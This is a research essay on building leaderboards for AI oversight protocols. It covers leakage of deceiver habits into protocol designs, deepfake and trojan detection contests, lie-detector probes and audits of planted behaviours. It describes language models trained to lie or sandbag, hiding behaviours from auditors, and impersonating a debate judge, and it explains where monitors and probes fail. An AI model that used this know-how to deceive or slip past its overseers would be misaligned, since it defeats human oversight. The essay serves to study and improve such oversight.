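ShinkaEvolve ranked first against the seen opponents and a distant second against the unseen ones. Its lead over FAMOU on the seen opponents was small enough to be chance, but its 44-point fall is much less likely to be. The unseen opponents may have been harder, but FAMOU fell by only 13 points against them.

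The reversal is even clearer in air hockey. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one simulated robot only against the competition's standard opponent and another mainly against earlier versions of itself. The first beat the standard opponent by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, while the second won by only 6.1 to 0.2. When the two robots played each other, the second won 14.3 to 0.7. A leaderboard that used only the standard opponent would have ranked the weaker robot first.

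Training against an opponent that keeps changing doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), two agents learned a simple board game by playing each other. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6%. The agents still won about half their games against each other, so their training scores didn't reveal the problem. Each had adapted to the other's habits and become worse at the game in general. Singh describes only one such collapse, but it shows how a protocol and a deceiver could improve against each other without the protocol getting better against other deceivers.

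### When varied opponents help

Several of these studies also found ways to reduce the problem. Lanctot and colleagues trained laser tag agents against a mixture of earlier opponents, which cut the losses with unfamiliar partners from 34–72% to 5.5–15%. Orsula's stronger robot trained against a pool of up to 25 opponents with balanced, aggressive and defensive styles. FAMOU added its own best strategies to the opponent pool as it found them, and gave more weight to the hardest opponent to beat.

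We can't tell how much of FAMOU's success came from its growing pool of opponents. FAMOU also checked promising strategies over 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games barely correlated with scores from longer tests. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, removing the longer tests did more harm than keeping the opponent pool fixed. They ran each comparison only once, and on only one type of game.

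To fix this, Singh replaced the learning opponent with a random player in 20% of games. This raised the average win rate against a random player to 77.1% over ten training runs. But the agent had now practised against the kind of opponent used in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would do better against an unfamiliar one.

More opponents may not help an agent that can't learn to tell them apart. In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed games in which players collect rocks, papers or scissors and then confront each other. Standard agents could learn to beat a group of specialist opponents by training against them, but did barely better than chance against the same specialists after training only against agents of their own kind. OPRE, a new design that separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out, won most of its games. A variant of OPRE did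 best against opponents it had trained against, but did worse than the original against unseen ones.

A more robust entry can therefore rank lower on a leaderboard with known opponents. Orsula's better robot scored fewer than half as many goals against the standard opponent, and the laser tag agents with mixed training earned slightly less with their usual partners on two of the three maps. A designer who wants to beat known opponents has a reason not to prepare for others.

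### How far judged arguments resemble these games

Some features of debate could make rankings of oversight protocols more stable than rankings of game-playing agents. A judge who can check a calculation will find the mistake whichever deceiver makes it, while no strategy in rock-paper-scissors is good against everyone. In most forms of debate, the honest debater reads the deceiver's argument before replying, so part of the protocol can adapt to a new opponent. A designer editing a page of instructions probably can't fit them to one opponent as closely as training over thousands of games can fit a neural network. But ShinkaEvolve's strategies were readable code rather than neural networks, and they still did badly against new opponents.

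Oversight is also harder than air hockey because a fallible judge, rather than the rules, decides who wins a debate. A deceiver can therefore exploit the judge's habits as well as the other debater's mistakes. In the training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model learned to impersonate the judge when no critic was present. A pool of models that only follow instructions to defend a wrong answer might never try this.

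Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a debate protocol either, because a deceiver can write any text. The closest substitute is to train a new deceiver against the finished protocol and measure how often it fools the judge. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since more training or a more capable model might find a better attack. A protocol that withstands a deceiver trained on a hundred debates could still fail against one trained on ten thousand, so the result means little unless the organiser also reports how much training the deceiver had.

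## Does knowledge of the deceiver leak into the design?

A protocol may do worse against a newly trained deceiver because the new one is better at lying, or because the protocol relied on habits that the test deceivers had and the new one lacks. The second problem is leakage, and it can enter through a protocol's prompts, thresholds or training. Suppose the deceivers in a pool nearly always repeat their answer in the last sentence, while honest debaters rarely do. A designer who notices this can tell the judge to distrust speeches that end this way. The score will then rise even on new questions, as long as the same deceivers argue them, so testing on new questions can't expose the leakage.

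A designer who keeps the best-scoring instructions may pick a version that makes the judge suspicious of repetition, without having noticed that the deceiver repeats itself.

### How designers learn about the deceivers

Designers can learn about the deceivers most directly by reading their instructions in the 2025 benchmark's public code. They can learn more from transcripts, which also show habits the instructions don't call for, such as a model's preference for certain phrases when it defends a false answer.

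Separate scores for each opponent can leak information even if the organiser hides all the text. If a new instruction raises a protocol's score against one opponent by ten points and leaves its other scores unchanged, the designer has learned something about that opponent.

A shared base model is a less obvious way for knowledge of the deceiver to leak into the design. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers for the 2025 benchmark and also served as some of the deceivers, so an instruction aimed at one of its habits could help against both the wrong answers and those deceivers' arguments. The judge may also belong to the same model family as the deceiver, as in the *FormalJudge* experiments. Such a judge might be unusually good or bad at detecting that deceiver's misleading arguments, and the result might not hold for a deceiver from another company.

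Later models may also train on papers about the benchmark. The training data for a judge released next year could include a description of the deceivers, with prompts and sample transcripts. This is contamination with information about the opponents instead of the questions, and it can happen without any action by the designer.

Finally, the same people often design both the deception and the defense against it. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) decided not to propose a detector because they knew how they had made the fakes. Oversight researchers have rarely avoided this overlap. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wrote both the protocols and the deceivers' instructions for their benchmark, and most teams in debate research also write both.

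### Learning about deception in general

Some of what designers learn from test deceivers also helps against other deceivers. For example, a rule that makes the judge check every quotation against its source should help against any deceiver that misquotes. Making the judge distrust repetition helps only against deceivers that repeat themselves, so that gain may disappear when the deceiver changes.

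Many rules fall in between. Companies train their language models on similar text with similar methods, so a rule that a designer learned from Claude's lies may also work on DeepSeek's. The same rule could still fail against a model that has learned through practice how to deceive.

Fitting a protocol to one deceiver can be the right choice for a company that knows which model it has to supervise. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, similarly recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception worries it most and choose a lie detector to match. This reasoning doesn't apply to a leaderboard, because its users want to know how protocols will do against deceivers nobody has built yet.

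### Deepfake contests

Deepfake detection contests are the closest parallel to oversight leaderboards that has a long record. The detector plays the role of the protocol, and the software that makes the fake images or videos plays the role of the deceiver. Most organisers report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

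Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge attracted 2,114 teams. The public leaderboard used 4,000 hidden clips, and the final ranking used 10,000 others. Half of the final clips came from the contest's own production process, with new actors and some new visual effects, and the other half came from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues found that submissions that scored well on the public leaderboard tended to score well in the final ranking, and that those that did well on the contest's clips tended to do well on the internet clips too.

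The order of the leaders depended much more on the kind of video. The table gives the log loss of the top five teams, in their final order. Lower is better, and giving every clip a 50% chance of being fake would score 0.693.

| Team | Contest clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
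| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

NTechLab was the best of the five on contest clips and the worst on internet clips, where it did slightly worse than the 50% answer. This reversal is partly a result of how the five were selected. They had the best combined scores, which were nearly equal, so a team that did better on one half almost had to do worse on the other. Still, a different mix of clips would have produced a different winner.

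The 2021 DeepFake Game Competition let both sides adapt by alternating weeks for submitting fake images with weeks for submitting detectors, three of each (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021, *DFGC 2021*). The organizers scored every detector against all the fakes on the previous week's leaderboard and allowed ten submissions a day. In the final detection week, which had 1,050 submissions, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.94 and the leaderboard median was 0.60.

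On two outside datasets, the best of these detectors reached only 0.682 and 0.732. The correlation between a detector's contest score and its outside score was 0.065 on one dataset and 0.189 on the other. With 28 entries on the final leaderboard, a true correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 could produce values this low by chance, but a strong relationship is unlikely. The contest ranking was therefore little help in choosing a detector to use elsewhere.

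Leakage probably explains some of this. Peng and colleagues stress the value of "side-information", and think teams could detect fakes well when they could infer or probe what the other side was doing. Some teams hardly needed to infer anything, because they competed on both sides. The team that won the fake-making contest came third in detection, and another team came second in both. These two teams trained their detectors partly on fakes from FaceShifter, a face-swapping method that all three top fake-makers had used. But the rules also restricted training to a single dataset of celebrity videos, which would have made the detectors weaker on other material even without leakage.

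The two best detectors from the Facebook challenge had the same problem in reverse, with an AUC of 0.98 on that challenge's test videos but less than 0.70 on the 2021 contest's fakes.

### Contests that gave away less

The SAFE challenge, which Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, kept its test videos secret throughout. Teams could submit programs up to three times a day, and the programs ran offline. The fakes came from 13 video generators. During the contest, teams saw separate scores for six of them, under anonymous names, and no scores for the other seven. The leading teams' mean AUC was 0.94 on the six generators with visible scores and 0.84 on the other seven.

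| Team | Public generators | Private generators |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| LEmma1727 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| DASH | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| ISPL-Realynx | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Truebees | 0.89 | 0.81 |

ISPL-Realynx rose from fourth to first, and LEmma1727 fell from second to last. The teams' training data probably explains these changes. ISPL-Realynx had trained on fakes from more than 45 generators. LEmma1727 and DASH, which used very similar methods, had trained on fakes from just one, a later version of a generator in the public group. They may have fallen because of this narrow training rather than anything they learned from the leaderboard.

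Trapeznikov and colleagues were more impressed by how well the detectors transferred, since the teams had never seen the test videos. They attributed the lower private scores partly to unusual generators, including one whose videos look like computer graphics. The fall from 0.94 to 0.84 therefore reflects harder fakes as well as any leakage. The change in the detectors' ranking is better evidence that testing against known opponents can favour some designs over others.

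The ranking held up better in the NTIRE 2026 challenge on low-quality deepfake images (*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, 2026). Hopf, Timofte and colleagues released the public test images only 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per team. They then ran the top seven detectors on a private set that added another way of making fakes and two more kinds of image damage, and saw no major shifts in ranking.

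AntInternational fell from first on the public set to third on the private set, while the other seven teams kept their order. Its AUC dropped from 0.923 to 0.869, whereas that of ShallowReal, the public runner-up, only dropped from 0.922 to 0.917. AntInternational was therefore a false winner, although its public lead was far too small to mean much.

The single submission may explain the stable order at NTIRE. Teams there could learn almost nothing from their public scores, while those in the 2021 contest could probe the other side's fakes for a week at a time. The order may also have held because NTIRE's private set was much closer to its public one than the outside datasets were in 2021. Nobody has run the same contest under both sets of rules, so we can't separate the two explanations.

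### Hidden trojans

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, tested detectors against a different kind of deception. A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker hides in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A detector checks whether a model contains one. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), evaluators tested detectors in rounds on sequestered data. The rounds moved from image classification to language tasks, game-like learning agents and large language models. The US standards agency NIST also hosted a public leaderboard, and the programme released datasets for outside researchers.

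The evaluators found that a detector that worked well in one domain often failed in another. The broad idea might carry over, but teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. The relative strength of the two main approaches also changed. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but it became much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger.

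A leaderboard that stopped after the early rounds could therefore have favoured the wrong approach for later models. These changes of domain are mostly distribution shift, since a detector for image models would struggle with text even if its designers knew nothing about the test trojans. They still matter for an oversight leaderboard because its deceivers will also change in size and design.

TrojAI's evaluators also had trouble deciding what counted as a trojan. Some models that no one had tampered with had learned exploitable shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass. A detector that flags such a model might be making a mistake or finding a real weakness.

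### Lie detectors trained on one kind of lie

Research on lie detectors for language models comes closer to oversight. Many are probes, small models trained to classify a language model's internal activity while it answers. Researchers train a probe on examples of honest and dishonest answers, then test it on other examples. If the probe has learned features specific to one kind of lie, it should do worse on others.

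Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions for the model, such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world." The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Across ten datasets of deceptive answers, the standard instruction gave a mean AUC of 0.689 and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

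Probes can therefore look almost perfect when the designer has seen the same kind of lie and do much worse, sometimes worse than chance, when they haven't. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on models that falsely denied knowing dangerous information. Most of the probes had an AUC between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually rated the lies as more honest than the truth. A probe trained on half of the false-denial dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half. The models' internal activity therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the other probes had learned a cue that was reversed on them.

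The most important difference for an oversight leaderboard is between lies that a researcher requests and lies that arise in other ways. The usual opponent pool contains only models that have been told to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared requested lies with lies they had trained into 13 models. One kind of model, for example, secretly did badly on mathematics questions asked in English. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For the three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on requested lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained-in lies, where 0.50 is chance.

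A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed what the model believed, which gave this detector an advantage.

They also checked whether the detectors' scores fell because the models had been trained to lie. For one behaviour, in which a model hides its belief about the user's gender, they produced the same lies with written instructions instead of training. Two detectors still did badly, so this type of lie was hard for them even without the training. The third scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained models.

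*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for SOLiD, an oversight protocol in which a lie detector picks out suspicious answers for a more expensive and reliable judge. The detectors had an AUC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies the models told without prompting.

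A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because when the researchers compared each unprompted lie with a truthful answer to the same question, the detector ranked the pair correctly only slightly more often than chance. They also advise caution because the lies that the detector missed were subtle and the sample was small. In one example, an AI system that screens shipments answers a religious leader's question about donations. The answer labelled deceptive and the truthful answer both disclose that explosives had passed through undetected, and they differ mainly in emphasis, so a careful person might not call the first one a lie either.

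Doubts about the labels affect other studies too. A model trained to say something false may come to believe it, and a detector that then finds no lie is right. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of models trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

### What the detectors had learned

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues that probes use in place of truth. In many training sets, the honest answers are also the ones the model is most likely to give, or the ones that follow its instructions. The researchers built tests in which the false answers had these features instead. In one, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones.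 A probe that confused honesty with following instructions would rate the wrong answer as more honest.

Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests of this kind. Many also failed to flag falsehoods from models playing a character such as a medieval physician. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke the instructions, passed all three tests. This suggests that better training examples can remove some unwanted cues, at least those the designers have thought of.

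Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to a standard set of everyday requests. On the test data, the detector caught 47% of lies but also flagged 7% of honest answers. With thresholds that flagged only 1% of each test set's honest answers, it caught 38% of lies.

*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with prompts of equal length. The paper's probes also carried over to another family of models and another way of requesting a lie. But a translated lie may differ from the original much less than an unprompted lie differs from a requested one.

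These failures show how much a detector can depend on the lies its designers happened to use, though none of them comes from years of competition on a leaderboard. A protocol that includes a trained lie detector, as SOLiD does, has the same weakness. Debate may depend less on the designers' choice of lies, because a judge can check an argument's content without recognising who wrote it.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

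An auditor has a broader task than a lie detector because it must find out what a model is hiding without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. For every behaviour, the researchers trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then used two methods to make the models less willing to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

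The best tool's success rate depended heavily on the training method. With the tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of all runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. These figures imply an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. If the benchmark had included only the models trained on documents, the tool would have looked close to a solution.

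The researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 covered six behaviours and both ways of planting them, but only the weaker of the two training methods for preventing confessions. Some tools that helped the agent on easier models made it less successful on models trained with the stronger method. The tools may have overfitted to the 12 development models, but the stronger method was meant to make models harder to audit, so difficulty alone might explain the result.

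To separate the two, someone would have to develop the tools again on models with the stronger training. If the new tools did much better than the original ones on other models of that kind, that would show that the choice of development models mattered.

### How to test for leakage

One test is to reverse the suspected cue, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Similarly, the organisers of the Facebook challenge added the logos of YouTube deepfake channels to genuine videos only, to catch detectors that had learned to associate the logos with fakes. For debate, a third model could rewrite both sides' speeches in the same style while keeping their arguments. If a protocol's lead then disappeared, that lead probably depended on style. These tests work only for cues that the organiser suspects, and rewriting might also remove real evidence of a lie.

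Leaving out one family of deceivers doesn't require a guess about the cue. Designers tune a protocol against every family except one, then face the missing family. They also tune a second copy against all the families. For family j, the benefit of having seen it is

score against j after tuning with j − score against j after tuning without j

Both protocols face the same deceivers and questions, so a difficult family of deceivers lowers both scores. If debate gained 8 points from practice against Claude deceivers and a rival protocol gained 2, a leaderboard with only known Claude deceivers would favour debate by 6 points. The families should have different base models, because two prompts for the same model may produce deceivers with the same habits.

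Researchers often use simpler versions of this test on lie detectors. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on requested lies and scores them on three other types. SOLiD is the closest case among oversight protocols. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained its detector on one dataset and used the protocol on another. The final models told about as few undetected lies as with a matched detector, particularly at strict settings and for larger models. But for one family of models, the detector wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Measuring only undetected lies would have missed most of the harm from the mismatch. No one appears to have published a full version of this test for debate or consultancy.

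A second approach is to have a separate team build new deceivers. To measure leakage, that team should not see the protocols, because deceivers built to defeat a particular protocol would measure its exploitability instead. The team also needs to work independently, since a team that borrows another's prompts, as Kenton and colleagues did, may build much the same deceivers. The deepfake organisers have used new fakes in this way for years, and Cooney and colleagues propose contests between teams that build lying models and teams that try to catch them. No one seems to have published a comparison of debate protocols against deceivers built by an independent team that had not seen the protocols.

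The most direct test is to compare designers who have seen the deceivers' transcripts with designers who haven't. An organiser would assign designers to the two groups at random and give them the same practice questions and the same number of scores. Each finished protocol would then face the known deceivers and a new group. For each designer, let

G = score against known deceivers − score against new deceivers

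If the new deceivers are simply better liars, G should rise by a similar amount in both groups. A higher average G among the designers who saw the transcripts would suggest leakage. If those designers also score higher than the other group against the new deceivers, they learned something about deception in general from the transcripts, and hiding transcripts would prevent that.

The comparison needs a fair number of designers. If G varied between designers with a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison with ten designers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 5 points. With fifty in each group, the detectable effect falls to a little over 2 points. AI agents would make this affordable, since a hundred agents working twenty hours each would cost $44,000 at the $22 an hour Wen and colleagues paid. The transcripts would have to be unpublished, because the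 agents might otherwise know them from training. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on an oversight protocol, with either people or agents.

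## Which holdout and refresh schemes would help

Designers need scores to improve their protocols, so an organiser can't and shouldn't stop them from learning about the test. The organiser can control which questions and deceivers designers see, how much each score reveals, and how long the same test stays in use. No single measure deals with overfitting, contamination and familiar deceivers all at once, so a leaderboard would have to combine several.

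### Hiding the questions or hiding their source

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, distinguishes the ability an organiser wants to measure, the distribution that test items come from, and the set of items on one test. In the 2025 oversight benchmark, the ability is helping a weak judge resist deception. The distribution is school mathematics problems with wrong answers invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the set is the test's 100 problems.

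If the organiser hides nothing, as in that benchmark, designers can write hints for individual questions. Hiding the questions prevents this, though scores still reveal a little about them, and rules such as the Ladder slow that leak. If the organiser also hides the distribution they are drawn from, designers know only what ability the test is meant to measure and have to prepare for many kinds of question.

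Regularly replacing the questions stops designers from exploiting particular questions, but not the habits of the model that writes the wrong answers. Suppose that model often leaves out the last step of a calculation, so that the wrong number is the smaller one 65% of the time. A designer could discover this from 100 old questions, because 65 out of 100 is three standard deviations above an even split. The designer could then tell the judge to pick the larger number when in doubt. If the judge is unsure about 20 questions in every 100, this gains about 3 points on every new set from the same generator. Sculley and colleagues' list of leaks in past Kaggle competitions includes contestants working out how an organiser had generated artificial data.

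According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, refreshing the test set, however often, doesn't reduce the harm from a question distribution that differs from real use. Hiding the distribution helps at first, because designers who don't know what will come up have to prepare broadly. But they learn more about it with every round, and they learn faster when rounds have more questions, so adding questions to make scores more precise also reveals the distribution sooner. The chapter proposes moving the distribution towards real use faster than designers can learn it. This argument rests on a mathematical model and simulations, and nobody has tried the approach on an oversight leaderboard.

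The same distinction applies to deceivers. A different base model with different training comes closer to a new distribution than a new prompt for a familiar model does, since the new prompt is like a new question from a known generator.

### What each scheme protects against

| Scheme | Failure it addresses | Guarantee or evidence | Cost | How designers could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission cap | Adaptive overfitting | Limits k in the error bounds; in practice only very tight caps stopped agents gaming | Fewer chances to improve | Extra accounts, or copying other teams' tuned entries |
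| One-bit feedback | Adaptive overfitting | Counting bound; agents did as well without scores on eight problems | Designers can't see how much a change helped | Finding a regularity, which may take only one or two answers |
| Minimum improvement | Adaptive overfitting | The Ladder's theorem, which is weak for small tests | Small real gains go unrecorded | Following the jumps over thousands of submissions |
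| Sealed final set | False winners | Standard bound for entries fixed in advance | New questions after every use | A leak, or a known distribution |
| Several independent benchmarks | Narrow tricks, distribution shift | Agents' methods carried over better | More runs, and more columns to leak | Exploiting a flaw the benchmarks share |
| Scheduled refresh | Contamination, memorisation | LiveBench's record; no guarantee for rankings | New questions and reruns | Learning the generator |
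| Hidden opponents | Fitting to known deceivers | Mixed results from deepfake contests | Building new deceivers | Exploiting habits the families share |

The first three schemes work well together. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) analyses a test that only accepts or rejects each change to a coding agent, and counts the situations that could lead to the kth acceptance. For the fifth acceptance in 50 decisions, the count is about 2.1 million. With that count, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 9.6 points on 1,000 questions, compared with 6.2 points for 50 entries fixed in advance. The paper also recommends estimating the variance from baseline runs before choosing the size of a holdout, since the worst-case formula can give a larger size than necessary.

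None of these three schemes would expose a protocol that exploits its judge's biases. Testing it on several benchmarks would expose this only if the benchmarks used different judges.

A sealed set loses its value as soon as anyone acts on the result. According to *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), held-out results that guide a later revision have become ordinary feedback, and the revision needs fresh held-out data. So a team that reads its final score, fixes the weakness it sees and asks for another run on the same questions is using them as a development set.

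### How LiveBench replaces its questions

LiveBench, a test of language models' general abilities, has one of the best-documented refresh schedules. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe 1,000 questions from recent competitions, news articles, papers and data sets, together with harder versions of older tasks. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month, renewing the whole test in about six months, and to keep each new batch private for a month. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. They also keep the code that generates questions secret and change it at every update, which partly hides the distribution of questions.

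LiveBench is still running. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's reimplementation of LiveBench both give a six-month update cycle. The 2026 paper uses results from recent updates for 58 models on 21 data sets. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page describes periodic releases, each with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method, so models are directly comparable within a release.

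After each monthly update, White and colleagues rerun all the models on the leaderboard. To keep this affordable, they limit the leaderboard to about 50 models and each update to about 200 questions. In October 2024, running a model on all 1,000 questions cost from $0.90 for Claude 3 Haiku to roughly $50 for the most expensive models. Even at the highest price, running 50 models on 200 questions would have cost about $500 a month. Most tasks also need little human work, because a script can generate new questions from fresh material.

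An oversight leaderboard would take more work to refresh. If 50 protocols faced five deceivers on 200 new questions, the organiser would need 50,000 runs, each with several speeches and a verdict. Scoring by ASD could double the number of runs. The organiser would also need a plausible wrong answer for every question, and if the same model wrote them all, they would keep the regularities that a refresh should remove.

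LiveBench's rankings hardly changed in its first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions. This is limited evidence that rankings survive a refresh, because successive versions shared around nine-tenths of their questions. The first update only added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. The 40 models also ranged from very weak to very strong, so the correlation could be high even if the leaders changed places. Comparing two editions with no questions in common would be more informative.

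### Comparing scores across editions

A protocol that scores 78% in spring and 73% in autumn may have faced harder questions in autumn. To find out, the organiser can run some of the same entries, called anchors, on both editions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends doing this whenever continuity matters, and otherwise treating the editions as separate tests.

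Subtracting the anchors' average change corrects for a uniform shift in scores, but an update can also stretch the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares two versions of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI model can complete half the time. For seven systems measured on both, the slope between the versions was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling in one version therefore corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 in the other. The paper recommends choosing anchors from across the old range of scores and from different model families. Anchors that all scored around 75% would be little help in converting a score of 50%.

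Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare different papers, offers a finer method. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) runs a panel of reference models on new items to estimate the items' difficulty, then places them on the existing scale. A leaderboard can instead rerun all its entries. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, so all the models serve as anchors. However, the Rasch model assumes that the same questions are hard for every entry, and different questions may be hard for debate than for a logic solver.

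An oversight anchor can't run as it did before if a company withdraws or updates its judge model, so a judge with downloadable weights would be safer. If designers tuned the anchors on the old questions, the anchors may also lose points on the new ones because of overfitting. An organiser who attributes the whole drop to harder questions and adds the points back would hide the overfitting that the refresh should expose. Protocols written before the first score came out, such as plain debate with untuned instructions, make better anchors.

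### Why adversarial refresh can stall

Instead of replacing questions at random, an organiser could add the questions that the best current protocol gets wrong. Researchers call a test that grows like this a dynamic benchmark. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied whether such a process keeps producing better models. In their basic version, each round goes like this:

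1. Developers build a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data.
2. Annotators find the cases in the real world that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organiser mixes these cases with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds, giving each group equal weight.

The final classifier takes a majority vote over all the rounds. After three rounds, its error is at most on the order of ε², provided the original data is close enough to the real world. With ε at 10%, that is on the order of 1%. But for any larger number of rounds, there are problems on which the error can stay at ε²/8 or more, so more rounds don't guarantee further progress.

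The process can stall because developers can reintroduce earlier errors. After a dozen rounds, the errors from any one round make up less than a tenth of the data, so a classifier allowed a 10% error rate can get all of them wrong again and still meet its target.

Most of the assumptions are generous: a perfect classifier exists, the annotators find every kind of error and label it correctly, and data is unlimited. Real benchmarks would probably do worse on all three counts. But the stalling result is a worst case, which shows that bad sequences exist but not that they are common. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly, so zero error was possible, but the average error levelled off above zero on both data sets.

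Progress may still last longer than three rounds in practice. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an experiment with 20 rounds of 550 new examples each. Workers found it harder to fool the model as it improved, and the researchers stopped at 20 because performance on their validation sets was beginning to level off.

Wrong labels make adversarial refresh riskier. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels exceeds ε, the cases with those labels can come to make up a substantial part of the data, because no classifier can get them right. In the programming benchmark that Elasky and Nakasako repaired, up to a third of the tasks had broken tests or ambiguous instructions. An organiser who kept adding the questions the leader got wrong would collect many tasks like these. Random noise does much less harm in an ordinary test. According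 to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an organiser who has unreliable annotators and wants a correct ranking should collect only one label per item.

Shirali and colleagues also found a better design, which runs three of these three-round processes in sequence, each starting from the errors of the ones before, and reaches an error on the order of ε³. They warn that this design is much more complicated to organise and that adding more layers may be impractical.

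Their theory concerns whether models improve, not whether a leaderboard ranks them correctly. A ranking can be distorted more directly if the organiser adds deceivers because they beat protocol A. The new pool is then biased against A, and protocol B may overtake it without being any better. New deceivers should therefore come from a process that doesn't depend on which protocol is leading, and some old ones should stay in the pool so that designers still have to account for them.

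Frequent refresh can still be useful for training. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), a company tests its own detector, which it trains through an open competition that updates its pool of fakes about every four hours. Later versions did better than the first on fakes from generators the first was not trained on, with AUC rising from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The later versions may have trained on those same generators, though, so the result shows the value of recent training data but doesn't show that the detectors would work on unfamiliar fakes.

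### A leaderboard with numbers

The design below combines most of these schemes. A family of deceivers means one base model with one method of training or instruction.

| | Open | Hidden | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Deceiver families | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| What designers see | Everything, including transcripts | One overall score, after a clear improvement | Nothing until the season ends |
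| Purpose | Development | Choosing ten finalists | Final ranking |

The open questions come from public sources. The other 1,500 test the same ability but come from private sources. This follows a proposal in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter to publish which ability is tested and some public examples, while keeping the real distribution private. The organiser divides the 1,500 private questions at random into the hidden and sealed sets, so the two sets differ only by chance, and a difference in scores larger than chance would produce has to come from the protocols. A separate team that hasn't seen any protocol builds the two sealed families.

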